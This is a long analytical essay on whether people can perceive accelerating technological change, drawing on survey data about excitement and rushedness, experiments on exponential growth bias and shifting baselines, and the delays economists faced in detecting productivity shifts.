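People with more education are much more likely to call life exciting. Across all years up to 2014, Smith and colleagues report that 34.2 percent of people without a high-school diploma did so, compared with 46.0 percent of high-school graduates and 62.0 percent of people who had attended college. The 27.8-point gap between the first and last groups is nearly four times as large as the whole increase since the 1970s.

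It may also explain most of that increase. Between 1973 and 2012, the proportion of American adults with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13 percent to 31 percent, while the proportion without a high-school diploma fell by even more. Suppose that 18 percent of adults moved from the lowest group to the highest, and that within each group people went on answering exactly as before. The exciting share would rise by

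0.18 × (62.0 − 34.2) = 5.0 points

which is about two-thirds of the actual rise of 7.3 points. On this calculation, most of the increase happened because more Americans came to lead the kind of life that graduates already led in 1973, with more interesting jobs and more money to spend on holidays.

The calculation assumes that education itself, or something that comes with it, makes life more exciting. If the effect instead comes from being better educated than one's neighbours, a general rise in education would leave the average unchanged. Some evidence supports this, because the gap between the most and least educated had shrunk to 9.7 points in 2012, but it was back to 27.6 points in 2014. The group without a diploma is now small, so its figures fluctuate.

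Class divides people even more sharply. The Baptist Messenger reports that in 2022, 25 percent of people who described themselves as lower class found life exciting, compared with 40 percent of the working class, 47 percent of the middle class and 63 percent of the upper class. The difference surely has more to do with money, work and worry than with technology, since all of these people live in the same country with the same technology, even if poorer households may own older gadgets.

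Happier people are also more likely to call their lives exciting, but happiness can't explain the long rise in excitement. In 2010–2014, 71.9 percent of very happy people called their lives exciting, as did 44.1 percent of the pretty happy and 28.7 percent of the not too happy. The share of Americans who were very happy fell from an average of 36 percent in the 1970s surveys that asked both questions to 31 percent in 2010–2014, which should have lowered the exciting share by about a percentage point. In 2010 happiness fell to a record low while excitement rose close to its peak, so the excitement question measures something besides general contentment.

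The Baptist Messenger finds that no marital status has been consistently associated with finding life more exciting since the 1970s. Men are more likely than women to call life exciting, by 5.6 points on average. Older people have usually been less likely to do so than the young, but in 2014 those over 65 were the most likely of any age group, at 53.7 percent. That result is strange if new technology makes life exciting, since the young were using much more of it.

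The newspaper focuses mainly on churchgoing, and concludes that people who never go to church are less able to see the excitement in their lives. In 2022, 37 percent of Americans who never attended religious services called life exciting, compared with 43 percent of all Americans. But in 1976, those who never attended were more likely to find life exciting, at 52 percent compared with 45 percent of everybody. They were only 12 percent of the population then, compared with 34 percent now, and the sample included fewer than 200 of them, so chance may explain their high score.

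Excluding people who never attend church, about 44 percent found life exciting in 1976 and 46 percent in 2022. Never attending may have meant something different in 1976, when it was unusual and perhaps appealed to adventurous people. Every comparison over fifty years has this problem, because who belongs to a group can change as much as how its members feel.

### Could the question register technology at all?

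The 2021 answers show that responses can change a lot when daily life changes suddenly, unless the switch to online questionnaires caused the whole fall. Americans said that life had become more routine, even though in little more than a year they had moved much of their work, schooling and medicine onto video calls, and scientists had developed, tested and mass-produced new vaccines. For many people, it was the fastest technological change they had ever dealt with at home.

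Their answer makes sense, because the question is about a person's life as a whole. A new job, a love affair or a trip abroad makes life exciting, but a better phone mostly doesn't. New technology can even make life duller, for instance by letting people do at home what used to require a trip into town. People also stop noticing a device once it works reliably. Someone who asks a phone for directions every morning is using satellites, radio networks and a detailed map of the world, but would rightly call the experience routine.

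People tend to judge what is normal by recent experience, which is known as the shifting baseline. The survey question doesn't give a standard of comparison, so each respondent chooses one, probably their own recent past or the lives of people they know. If those standards rise as fast as technology improves, the share of people who call their lives exciting will stay level whatever the rate of improvement. We would therefore expect a flat or slowly rising share with or without an acceleration, so seeing one is weak evidence either way.

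People can answer very differently when a survey asks them to compare the present with the past. In December 2013 the AP-NORC Center asked Americans how life in the country had changed since 1972, and 54 percent said it had got worse while about 3 in 10 said it had got better, according to PBS NewsHour's *Most Americans have a gloomy outlook for life in 2050* (2014). People who remembered the early 1970s were especially nostalgic. Yet over those forty years the share of Americans who called life exciting had risen, and the share who said they were very or pretty happy had stayed at around nine in ten. Those answers don't show that the country was doing well, but they do show that memories of a period can differ from what people said at the time. Memories of the 1970s as slower call for the same caution.

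The survey also asked people what the biggest change had been. Those who thought life had improved were more likely to mention computers and technology, while those who thought it had declined more often named politics, the economy, moral values or family life. This suggests that many people have something other than technology in mind when they think about how much the world has changed.

National gloom can also hide any effect of technology. According to Gallup's *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low*, 59.2 percent of Americans in 2025 expected to have a high-quality life in five years, the lowest share in almost two decades of measurement. The share had fallen by 9.1 points since 2020, including 3.5 in the latest year, although productivity was growing faster than before the pandemic and AI was improving quickly. If later surveys also find that few people call life exciting, this gloom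 would be enough to explain it, so the result would not show that people had failed to notice new technology.

The General Social Survey's own data allow a better test, because the survey also asks whether people use computers and the internet. A researcher could compare people of the same age, education and income to see whether those who went online early became more likely to find life exciting than those who did not. If they did, it would still be unclear whether the internet had made them excited or excitable people had been more likely to go online early. But if there were no difference, there would be little reason to look for an effect of technology in the national average.

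### Quick, quicker and too quick

Other surveys include direct questions about the pace of change. American Mensa's *Tensions in an Accelerating World*, written by an employee of the advisory firm Brunswick Group, describes the firm's survey of 42,965 people in 26 countries and territories. Judging by the events the article mentions, the survey took place in 2017. In the United States, 83 percent of people said that technology was changing quickly, compared with 72 percent in North America as a whole, 70 percent in Asia and 67 percent in Europe. The article concludes that "everyone is feeling technological acceleration".

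The figures do not support that conclusion, because the question was about speed, not acceleration. To find out whether people felt an acceleration, Brunswick would have had to ask whether technology was changing faster than it used to, or repeat the question some years later and see whether more people said "quickly".

The answers also match actual growth poorly. American productivity grew unusually slowly in the 2010s, yet five in six Americans during that decade described technological change as quick. In 2017 the economies of China and India were growing by nearly 7 percent a year, more than twice as fast as the European Union's, but Asians were only 3 points more likely than Europeans to say "quickly". The gap may be small partly because much new technology comes from the same few companies and reaches every country at about the same time. People may also be repeating what they have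 heard rather than reporting what they have observed. By 2017 Americans had been reading for twenty years that technology was changing very quickly.

Expectations show the same mismatch. In rich countries, 22 percent of employees thought their employer was unlikely to exist in a similar form in twenty years, compared with 16 percent in emerging economies, which were generally growing faster. Workers in Japan, where the economy had barely grown in a generation, were the most pessimistic, with a third expecting their employer to disappear or change beyond recognition. Perhaps people in a fast-growing country expect their firm to survive because it is doing well, whereas slow growth makes new machines seem like a threat.

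The article supports its claim with figures from the US National Intelligence Council on how long inventions took to reach a quarter of Americans, from 46 years for electricity to 7 for the internet. Like the popular figure for radio, these depend on the starting date. The internet took 7 years from its commercial launch, but almost 30 from 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET began operating.

American surveys of attitudes to science and the European Union's Eurobarometer polls have a longer history of asking whether people agree that science makes our way of life change too fast. The question usefully names science as the cause, but it mixes speed with approval. People who think change is extremely fast and are delighted about it have to disagree, while people who dislike what little they think has changed since 1990 may well agree. A rise in agreement could therefore mean that people have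 noticed faster change, or that they have grown less fond of the same amount of it. To tell these apart, a survey would need to ask separately how fast things are changing and how fast people would like them to change.

### Are people more rushed?

Hartmut Rosa's theory predicts that people will feel more and more pressed for time over the decades, even though each machine, taken alone, saves time. Surveys can test this prediction more directly. Rosa thinks that his three kinds of acceleration drive one another in a cycle that sustains itself once it starts. Faster machines change how people work and live together. Skills, contacts and possessions then go out of date sooner, so people who don't keep renewing them fall behind. People respond by packing more into each day, which leaves them short of time, so they want faster machines.

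The General Social Survey has asked about this too. One question asks whether people feel rushed all the time, even over things they have no choice about doing, or just some of the time, or hardly ever. A follow-up asks how often they have time on their hands that they don't know what to do with. The page *bored*, which documents the follow-up, gives the number of people who chose each answer in three surveys. As percentages of those who answered, they come to this:

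| Time on their hands | 1982 | 2004 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quite often | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Just now and then | 41% | 39% | 41% |
| Almost never | 41% | 50% | 49% |

Between 1982 and 2004 spare time became scarcer, as Rosa would expect, but people's answers were almost the same in 2016 as in 2004. Over those twelve years smartphones and social media spread to most of the population, and employers became able to reach their staff at any hour. If technology drives the pace of life, these should have been among the most hurried years in history.

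The earlier fall in idle time may have had little to do with technology. In 1982 the United States was in a deep recession, with almost a tenth of the labour force out of work, and unemployed people often have more time than they want. By 2004 the unemployment rate was between 5 and 6 percent, so some of the fall may reflect more people having jobs.

The figures have other weaknesses. Only 499 people answered in 2016, so the survey could have missed a change of 3 or 4 points since 2004. The figures also lack the usual corrections for who took part. The follow-up question probably left out people who had just said they always felt rushed, which may be why 442 of the 1,860 people in the 1982 survey have no answer to it. If the share of people who always feel rushed has grown, the table leaves out more of the busiest Americans than it used to, and the true increase in time pressure is larger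 than it shows.

Researchers who study time use have found a similar pattern. The American sociologist John Robinson tracked answers to the question about feeling rushed from the 1960s onwards. Over the decades, more people said they always felt rushed, even though their diaries showed more free time, but the trend later reversed, as he reported in *Americans Less Rushed But No Happier* (2013). In Britain, Oriel Sullivan and Jonathan Gershuny compared national time diaries from 2000 and 2015 in *Speed-Up Society?* (2018) and found no general speed-up. Respondents recorded what they were doing every ten minutes, including anything they were doing at the same time, so researchers could see whether people were switching activities more often or doing more things at once.

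Robinson's earlier results fit Rosa's theory fairly well. People had more free time but felt they had less. This makes sense if the amount they thought they should do in that time grew faster than the time itself, but it is hard to explain if feeling rushed depends only on how much free time people have. The later results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because it isn't obvious why Rosa's circle of acceleration would stop just as smartphones arrived.

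A defender of Rosa could answer that people judge whether they are rushed by the standards of their own time. Someone who deals with eighty messages a day may feel no more hurried than her mother did with ten letters, because everyone she knows gets as many. On this view, the pace of life has kept rising but people have stopped remarking on it. That is a reasonable defence against Robinson's question and the one about idle time, but it works less well against diaries, which record what people did whether or not they felt rushed. The defender would have to add that ten-minute slots are too coarse, since a person can glance at a phone five times in ten minutes and write down only "cooking".

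Another possible answer is that the pace of life rose for most of the twentieth century and then levelled off, because people need to sleep and eat and can do only so many things at once. This would reconcile the older surveys with the newer ones. But if it is right, surveys of how rushed people feel can no longer show whether technology is accelerating, because people who are already as busy as they can be will give the same answer however fast it improves.

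## How well can people judge growth and change?

Psychologists have tested how well people judge change by asking questions with correct answers, such as how large a growing number will become or how far public opinion has moved. Surveys that ask whether life is exciting or rushed can't test this, because those questions have no correct answer. Many of the experiments ask for predictions, and failing to predict growth is different from failing to notice it as it happens. The emperor who agrees to the chessboard bargain fails to predict how large the piles of grain will become, but he could still notice them growing from one square to the next.

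### Predicting growth

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people figures that rose exponentially from year to year and asked them to estimate the value for 1979. Nine out of ten gave an answer less than half the correct value.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a follow-up by Wagenaar and Timmers from 1978, describes the pattern in these errors. If each step multiplies the series by e^b, people continue it as if each step multiplied it by

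αe^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. Suppose something doubles every year. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people extrapolate as though it grew by 15 percent a year. After ten years it is 1,024 times as large, and they expect it to be 4 times as large. As the title says, a longer series of figures does not help them.

In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people misjudge exponential change considerably less when a series falls than when it rises. About a quarter of the people who saw the series as numbers answered correctly. People may therefore grasp progress in computing better from the falling price of a calculation than from the rising number of calculations per dollar.

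The economists Stango and Zinman called the error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes their definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Stango and Zinman studied household finance and found that people with more of the bias borrow more and save less. In an experiment by McKenzie and Liersch, reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line for forty years. At 7 percent interest, $1,000 would become $3,800 in that time if it grew in a straight line, but with compound interest it becomes about $15,000.

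People can extrapolate some trends well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. Participants continued straight lines accurately and almost without bias, but underestimated exponential curves when the points were noisy.

All of these experiments test predictions, and the bias matters only when growth is fast or the period is long. At 2 percent growth, a straight-line forecast takes output per person from $50,000 to $60,000 in ten years, which is less than 2 percent too low. So the bias can't explain why people might miss a change in productivity growth, though it could badly distort their expectations of computing power. Predicting straight-line growth is also fairly sensible outside the laboratory, because most things that grow exponentially eventually level off.

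### The first weeks of Covid

The pandemic gave researchers an example of exponential growth that everyone had heard about. For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) questioned 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, on 25 and 26 March 2020. They described a country with 974 infections, where infections were growing by 26 percent a day and precautions could reduce the growth rate to 9 percent. Some students read these percentages, and others read the equivalent doubling times of 3 and 8 days. Some estimated the number of cases, and others estimated how long the country had before cases reached a million. The table gives the median answers.

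| Question | Correct answer | Median, given percentages | Median, given doubling times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days until a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

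If the country added the first day's increase every day, it would have about 8,600 cases after a month. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to that than to a million. Yet the students who estimated how long the same growth would take were about right. This suggests that people have some sense of when exponential growth will reach a given size, even when they have no sense of how large it will be on a given day.

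The question about cases avoided comes closest to acceleration, because students had to judge the effect of a change in the growth rate. Among students who read percentages, 94 percent underestimated that effect, while 90 percent underestimated the fast growth and 65 percent underestimated the slow growth. In a later paper, *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele again found the bias most common when people judge a change in the growth rate. But the students were predicting the effects of a change that had been described to them, not noticing one for themselves.

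Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the total number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March. They recruited the participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

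These participants had just lived through the five days, in a week when the news was hard to avoid. They knew that cases were rising but mostly missed that the daily increases were getting larger. This is fairly direct evidence that people can fail to perceive exponential growth as it happens, though it concerns a published count they had to remember from the news, not something they could see around them.

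In a second experiment, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. Their guesses about the past week curved upwards more than those of the other half. The warning was true, so it made them more accurate. But the result also means that people will report more acceleration after being told about it, which is a problem for any survey on the pace of technology.

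In the third experiment, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and the doubling time, then asked them to forecast the number of cases fifteen days ahead. People who worked towards the forecast in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 percent higher than people who estimated it directly.

Straight-line forecasts and straight-line memories should have opposite effects on whether growth seems to be speeding up. Suppose something doubles every year, from 100 to 200, 400 and then 800. A person who forecasts in straight lines sees it rise from 200 to 400 and expects 600 next, but gets 800. She then expects 1,200 and gets 1,600. Because her forecasts fall short by more each year, steady exponential growth will feel to her like an acceleration. A person who remembers in straight lines recalls the rise from 100 to 800 as roughly 100, 330, 570 and 800, with equal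 gains every year, and will say that growth hasn't sped up. Kurzweil's intuitive linear view is mainly about forecasts. Nobody seems to have tested which error is stronger when people think about technology.

### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

People can also stop noticing a change because they get used to it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how long this takes for the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about weather in each county and week. They then compared places where a given temperature was new with places that had already had it for several years.

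People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. But after about five years in a row of unusual cold, they no longer found it worth mentioning. Extra posting about humid heat seemed to fade even faster, though those estimates are less precise. The pattern is consistent with people judging the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

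Moore and colleagues then applied this shifting baseline to climate projections with high emissions. By the end of the century, the country would be far hotter than it was around 2000, but a typical year would be only slightly warmer than people had come to expect. About a quarter of years would seem cool.

People still minded extreme temperatures long after they had stopped remarking on them. Even after five to ten years, these temperatures lowered the mood of posts on other subjects. If technology works the same way, people could go on being pleased or stressed by a change that they no longer talk about.

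Suppose people judge technology against what was normal five years ago. At 1 percent growth a year, the present is 5.1 percent ahead of that baseline, and at 2 percent it is 10.4 percent ahead. People could therefore still notice how fast technology is moving, even if they lose track of how far it has come. If growth rises from 1 to 2 percent, the gap roughly doubles over five years and then stays the same. To recognise the acceleration after that, people would have to remember that the gap used to be smaller, which is hard if recent years dominate their memory. If growth is superexponential, the gap keeps widening, and each year should seem more remarkable than the last unless it also takes a wider gap to impress people.

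The five-year figure may not apply to technology. Temperatures go up and down, so people need several years to learn what is normal. Phones rarely get worse, which should make the baseline for technology move faster than the one for weather. But people also keep reminders of old technology, in films and at the back of drawers, and they have no such reminders of an average March in 2009. That should make the baseline for technology move more slowly. Posts also show only what people think is worth saying. Someone who no longer mentions the heat might still answer correctly if asked whether summers had got hotter.

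People perceive increases in sound and light as smaller than they are. According to a short essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, perceived loudness grows as the 0.6 power of a sound's amplitude, and perceived brightness as about the 0.33 power of the light's intensity. If people sensed the pace of technology as they sense brightness, the sixfold increase that Kurzweil's law implies for 2026 would feel like a 1.8-fold increase. Nobody has measured such an exponent for technology, and there may not be one.

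### Gradual improvement and sudden arrival

The way a trend is presented also affects how large it seems. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about an imaginary town known for its cold winters and for skating on the lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

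People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also rated the temperature change as larger, at 7.3 compared with 6.6, though they had not seen any temperatures. A third experiment, with 247 people and real records, gave the same result for perceived impact.

A second experiment with 398 people points to one reason. Liu and colleagues asked participants whether the data contained a sudden change. All the series changed at a constant rate, but 73 percent of people who saw the lake data said there was a sudden change, as did 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. People who saw a break also rated the impact higher. A statistical model for detecting breaks also detected them falsely. A small shift in temperatures is hard to see amid the ordinary variation between years, but a run of frozen winters followed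 by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a sudden change.

A majority, 56 percent, reported a sudden change in a smooth trend even when they could see the temperatures. But the question defined a break rather loosely, as any point that departed clearly from the typical pattern, so a person who had spotted one unusual winter could reasonably say yes.

Many technologies improve gradually in some ways and gain new abilities all at once in others. A phone's camera gets a little better each year, but the phone either can translate a menu or can't. People who followed the ratings of chess computers saw steady progress, while others heard in 1997 that a computer had beaten the world champion and could easily have concluded that computers had suddenly improved that year.

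If this carries over, people will overrate progress that comes as a list of new things machines can do, and underrate progress that only makes things cheaper or more reliable. Several smooth trends that cross useful thresholds in the same few years would look like an acceleration, while a real acceleration in battery durability, for example, could go unnoticed.

The experiment doesn't quite establish this for technology. Its participants saw eighty years at once, which nobody living beside the lake does. Losing the chance to skate may also upset people more than a line on a graph does, and Liu and colleagues accept that emotion may be part of the explanation. Finally, a sudden change in the level of something is different from a rise in its growth rate, although people who think they have seen a sudden change may well describe it as faster growth.

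### Judging how opinions have changed

In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) tested how well people judge past changes in public opinion. They used 51 questions that pollsters had asked Americans at least ten years apart, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and race. Each person in a representative sample of 943 saw 20 of the questions and estimated the results of the earliest and latest polls.

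The average estimate of the change was wrong for 49 of the 51 questions. People overestimated the change on 29, underestimated it on 10 and got the direction wrong on another 10. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, but it had fallen.

In *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, his informal account of the research, Mastroianni says he expected older people to do better on periods they had lived through. They did no better, no matter how far back the question went. This weakens arguments about the pace of change that rest on having been there. Mastroianni thinks people were relying on a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. The equivalent stereotype for technology is that everything keeps changing faster, and people who believe it could answer a question about the pace of change without recalling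 anything.

People also infer change from conspicuous events. Mastroianni describes a study by Tankard and Paluck, who questioned Americans shortly before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. People's own support had not changed, but they thought other people's had grown. A famous product launch might affect judgments of technology similarly.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reply that Mastroianni and Dana expected people to be as precise as pollsters. They reanalysed that research together with two other studies, covering 2,236 people. Across the questions, the average perceived change correlated with the actual change at about 0.7 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Among people who thought an attitude had changed, 70 percent got the direction right. Nearly everyone gave larger estimates for the attitudes that had changed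 more.

Both accounts of the data are correct. People know roughly which attitudes have changed a lot and which have hardly changed, but they get the amounts wrong. They exaggerate most changes, yet Vartanova and colleagues find that people underestimate the fastest ones, such as the growth in support for gay marriage. If people misjudge technology in the same way, slow and fast periods will seem more alike than they were, which would make an acceleration harder to detect.

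Americans did worse at judging changes during the pandemic. *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times* (Diep, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, analyses estimates that 644 people made in April 2021. They estimated how thirteen aspects of American society had changed in the six months after April 2020 and over the whole year. For the twelve aspects that Diep could check, they got the direction of change right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than tossing a coin.

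Accuracy varied widely around this average. More than 80 percent of answers about depression and racial prejudice got the direction of change right, but only about a fifth or fewer of those about unemployment and deaths from all causes did. Unemployment had fallen by 59 percent over the year, because April 2020 was the worst month for layoffs, but most people said it had risen. I suspect that many of them were comparing the present with life before the pandemic, despite the question's wording, which would mean they got the baseline wrong rather than the change.

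People were right more often about changes over six months (64 percent) than over a year (40 percent). Diep suggests that longer periods are harder to recall, and that days in lockdown blurred together. But in the figures he used, violent crime, political polarisation and life satisfaction had all got worse after six months and better after twelve. Someone who remembered nothing and always answered "worse" would have been right about all three over six months and wrong about all three over a year. Some of the changes were also tiny. Concern about climate change had risen by 0.1 percent in six months, and anyone who said it had fallen slightly was counted as wrong.

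Technology ought to be easier to judge than attitudes or death rates, because most people can remember whether they had a smartphone in 2005 but can't see what share of Americans hold some opinion. But these experiments asked only about the change between two dates, and judging an acceleration requires three. If a person's recollections of three equally spaced dates have independent errors of typical size σ, the typical error is 1.4σ for one change and 2.4σ for the difference between two successive changes. That difference is usually smaller than the changes themselves, so the errors are more likely to obscure it.

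### The technology people grew up with

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues on OUPblog that people's satisfaction adjusts to the technology around them, particularly what they grew up with. He calls this hedonic normalisation. A petrol car would seem miraculous to an ancient Roman, is familiar and boring to a New Yorker today, and will seem primitive and filthy to somebody in Cairo in the twenty-third century. We imagine that life in Pompeii, with dung and rotting vegetables in the streets, was miserable because we would be miserable there, but its people had never known anything else.

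A reader objected that if people were used to the dirt, they would have had no reason to clean it up. Agar answered that people can want something better without suffering from its absence the way a visitor would. He thinks new technology does make people happier, but mainly the generation that first gets it, and that the effect then wears off. But Agar is writing about happiness, and a person can be fully used to her phone and still know that it is far better than her last one.

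His baseline is also much older than the one in the weather study. Suppose that technology improves by a steady 2 percent a year, and that a woman's idea of normal was fixed when she was ten. At twenty, she lives with technology 22 percent better than that. At fifty, it is 121 percent better. The rate of improvement hasn't changed, but the gap has grown so much that she could easily say progress was speeding up. Everyone who reached fifty in such an economy would have the same experience, including her grandparents. If her baseline instead stayed five years behind the present, the gap would stay the same and she wouldn't get that impression.

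No experiment shows which baseline people use for technology, or whether they use one at all. Apparently, no experiment has asked people to compare the pace of technological change in two periods and checked their answers against a measure, either. Software developers have misjudged how much AI tools changed their speed, but that concerns single tasks rather than the pace of progress. Researchers could run a laboratory version without much difficulty by giving people a program that improves over an hour, at a steady rate for some and at a rising rate for others, and asking them to say when it starts getting better faster.

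## How large must an acceleration be before anyone can be sure of it?

Even someone with a perfect memory would struggle to recognise most accelerations, because growth rises and falls from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. A recession can lower growth by more than any new machine raises it. Anyone looking for a change in trend has to decide whether a run of good years is a real change or luck.

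Suppose growth averages 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that it falls between 0 and 4 percent in about two years out of three. An average over n years is steadier, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Its typical error, the standard error, is 2/√n points. A common rule is to believe in a change only if it exceeds two standard errors, since luck alone produces a gap that large about one time in twenty. For a rise of Δ points, this takes

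n = (2 × 2/Δ)² years

The first column of results in the table follows from this formula. The other two show what happens under less generous conditions.

| Rise in growth | Years needed if the earlier average is known exactly | Years needed for an 80% chance of detection | Years needed if the earlier average comes from 22 years of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 64 | 129 | never |
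| 1 point | 16 | 32 | 59 |
| 2 points | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Halving the size of a rise quadruples the time needed to detect it. A rise of 5 points shows in the first year, while a rise of half a point takes most of a lifetime to detect. These times are optimistic, because a rise of 1 point only just reaches the threshold on average after 16 years, and random variation would hide it half the time. It takes twice as long to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

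The last column also accounts for uncertainty in the earlier average. The slow period from 1973 to 1995 provides 22 years of data, which leaves its average uncertain by about 0.4 points. With that much uncertainty, no amount of later data can confirm a rise of half a point by this rule.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. He thinks people would hardly notice this from one year to the next, though it would matter enormously over several decades. After thirty years, output would be about 16 percent higher than without AI, but by the table's estimate, statisticians would need another thirty-four years to be confident that growth had risen.

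The formula also assumes that each year's luck is independent of the last year's. Booms and slumps usually last longer than a year, so a run of good years is weaker evidence of an acceleration than the formula implies. If the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.3, the 16 years needed become about 30. Errors in measuring output lower this correlation, because an overestimate of this year's output makes growth look too high this year and too low next year.

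A third assumption is that we know when the change happened. Someone who searches the whole record for the largest break will find one by luck more often than one time in twenty, so they need a stricter test. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) applied a test of this kind to American productivity outside farming from 1948 to 2003, a period that includes both the slowdown of the 1970s and the recovery of the 1990s. It found that luck alone would produce a break as large as the biggest one about one time in ten. That is surprisingly weak evidence for two changes that economists now treat as established, though the test was less sensitive because it allowed for only one break.

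Finally, a large jump can be real without lasting. Productivity surged in 2020 and 2021 because millions of people lost their jobs in the pandemic and then went back to work. A rise of 5 points in one year shows that something has happened, but it takes longer to find out whether technology caused it.

### How long did economists take?

Edge and colleagues found that the yearly variation in American productivity growth was about as large as the two shifts, roughly 1.5 points. By the formula, detecting either shift would therefore take four years, or five if the earlier average is based on 22 years of data.

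Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to appreciate the full size of the 1970s productivity slowdown. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, put trend productivity growth at 2.8 percent a year in 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977. It lowered its estimate to 1.5 percent only in 1979, six years after the slowdown began. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, report the common view that policymakers in the meantime overestimated how fast the economy could grow and set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

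The acceleration of the mid-1990s went unrecognised until about 2000. For the start of each year, the table shows the Council's estimate of the trend, the estimate from a regular survey of professional forecasters, and the official figure for growth in 1996 as it stood at the time.

| Start of | Council's estimate of the trend | Forecasters' estimate of the trend | Official figure for growth in 1996 |
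| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 1.2% | 1.6% | |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The forecasters could hardly have done better with the figures they had. In early 1997, official data put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.7 percent, but two years later that figure had been revised to 2.5 percent. Even someone with a perfect statistical method would have concluded in 1997 that growth was slowing.

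Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these estimates well. Each year, forecasters behave as if they moved their estimate of the trend 11.5 percent of the way towards the latest growth figure. If growth rises and stays up, they take nearly six years to recognise half of the change. This caution keeps them from overreacting to a single good year, but they can still be raising their estimates as a boom ends. The survey's figure reached 2.6 percent in early 2004, a year before growth fell again.

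Using more kinds of data can shorten the delay. In *Tracking the new economy*, an earlier version of their research, Kahn and Rich found that productivity figures alone could not establish a change in trend. They added pay and consumer spending per hour worked, which should both follow productivity in the long run. Their model assumes that the economy is in one of two states, with trend growth of either 2.9 or 1.3 percent, and estimates the probability of each. With only the data available at the time, the model would have produced the first sign of the 1990s acceleration within a year and conclusive evidence within two.

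However, Kahn and Rich built the model after the acceleration and knew what it had to find. It faced a harder test in 2005, when it began to signal a return to slow growth. About a year later, statisticians revised their figures for pay upwards, and the model's probability of slow growth fell below 5 percent. On that basis, Kahn and Rich called the signal a "false alarm" in November 2006. But the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which they wrote with a colleague, dates the start of the slow period to early 2005, so the original signal was correct.

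Models of this kind give no clear answer about the present. Using data up to late 2024, the Cleveland Fed estimated a 41 percent probability that the economy was in the fast state. A similar model at the San Francisco Fed gave 57 percent at the end of 2025 using labour productivity, but only 21 percent using total factor productivity. The simple formula suggests that this uncertainty will last. Growth since 2019 has been about 0.7 percentage points higher than in the twelve years before, and with yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, a rise of that size takes about 18 years to confirm.

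### Greenspan's hunch

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, recognised the acceleration of the 1990s before the statistics showed it. He relied heavily on what businesses told him. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) follows his reasoning through the transcripts of the committee that sets interest rates.

In December 1992 Greenspan told the committee about a breakfast with manufacturers who said their reorganisation had only just begun. He suggested that companies had got little out of their computers for years because they lacked the software, which was now arriving. Three years later, he proposed more broadly that technology was changing business fundamentally. He said the change didn't show up in the productivity figures because "the data are lousy", and expected to wait five to ten years to find out whether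 he was right.

Greenspan also inferred from accounting that output per hour must be rising faster than the official figures showed. If hourly pay rises by 4 percent and output per hour by only 1 percent, the labour cost of each product rises by about 3 percent, and companies have to raise prices or accept lower profits. But in the mid-1990s, pay was rising while inflation was stable and profits were growing quickly.

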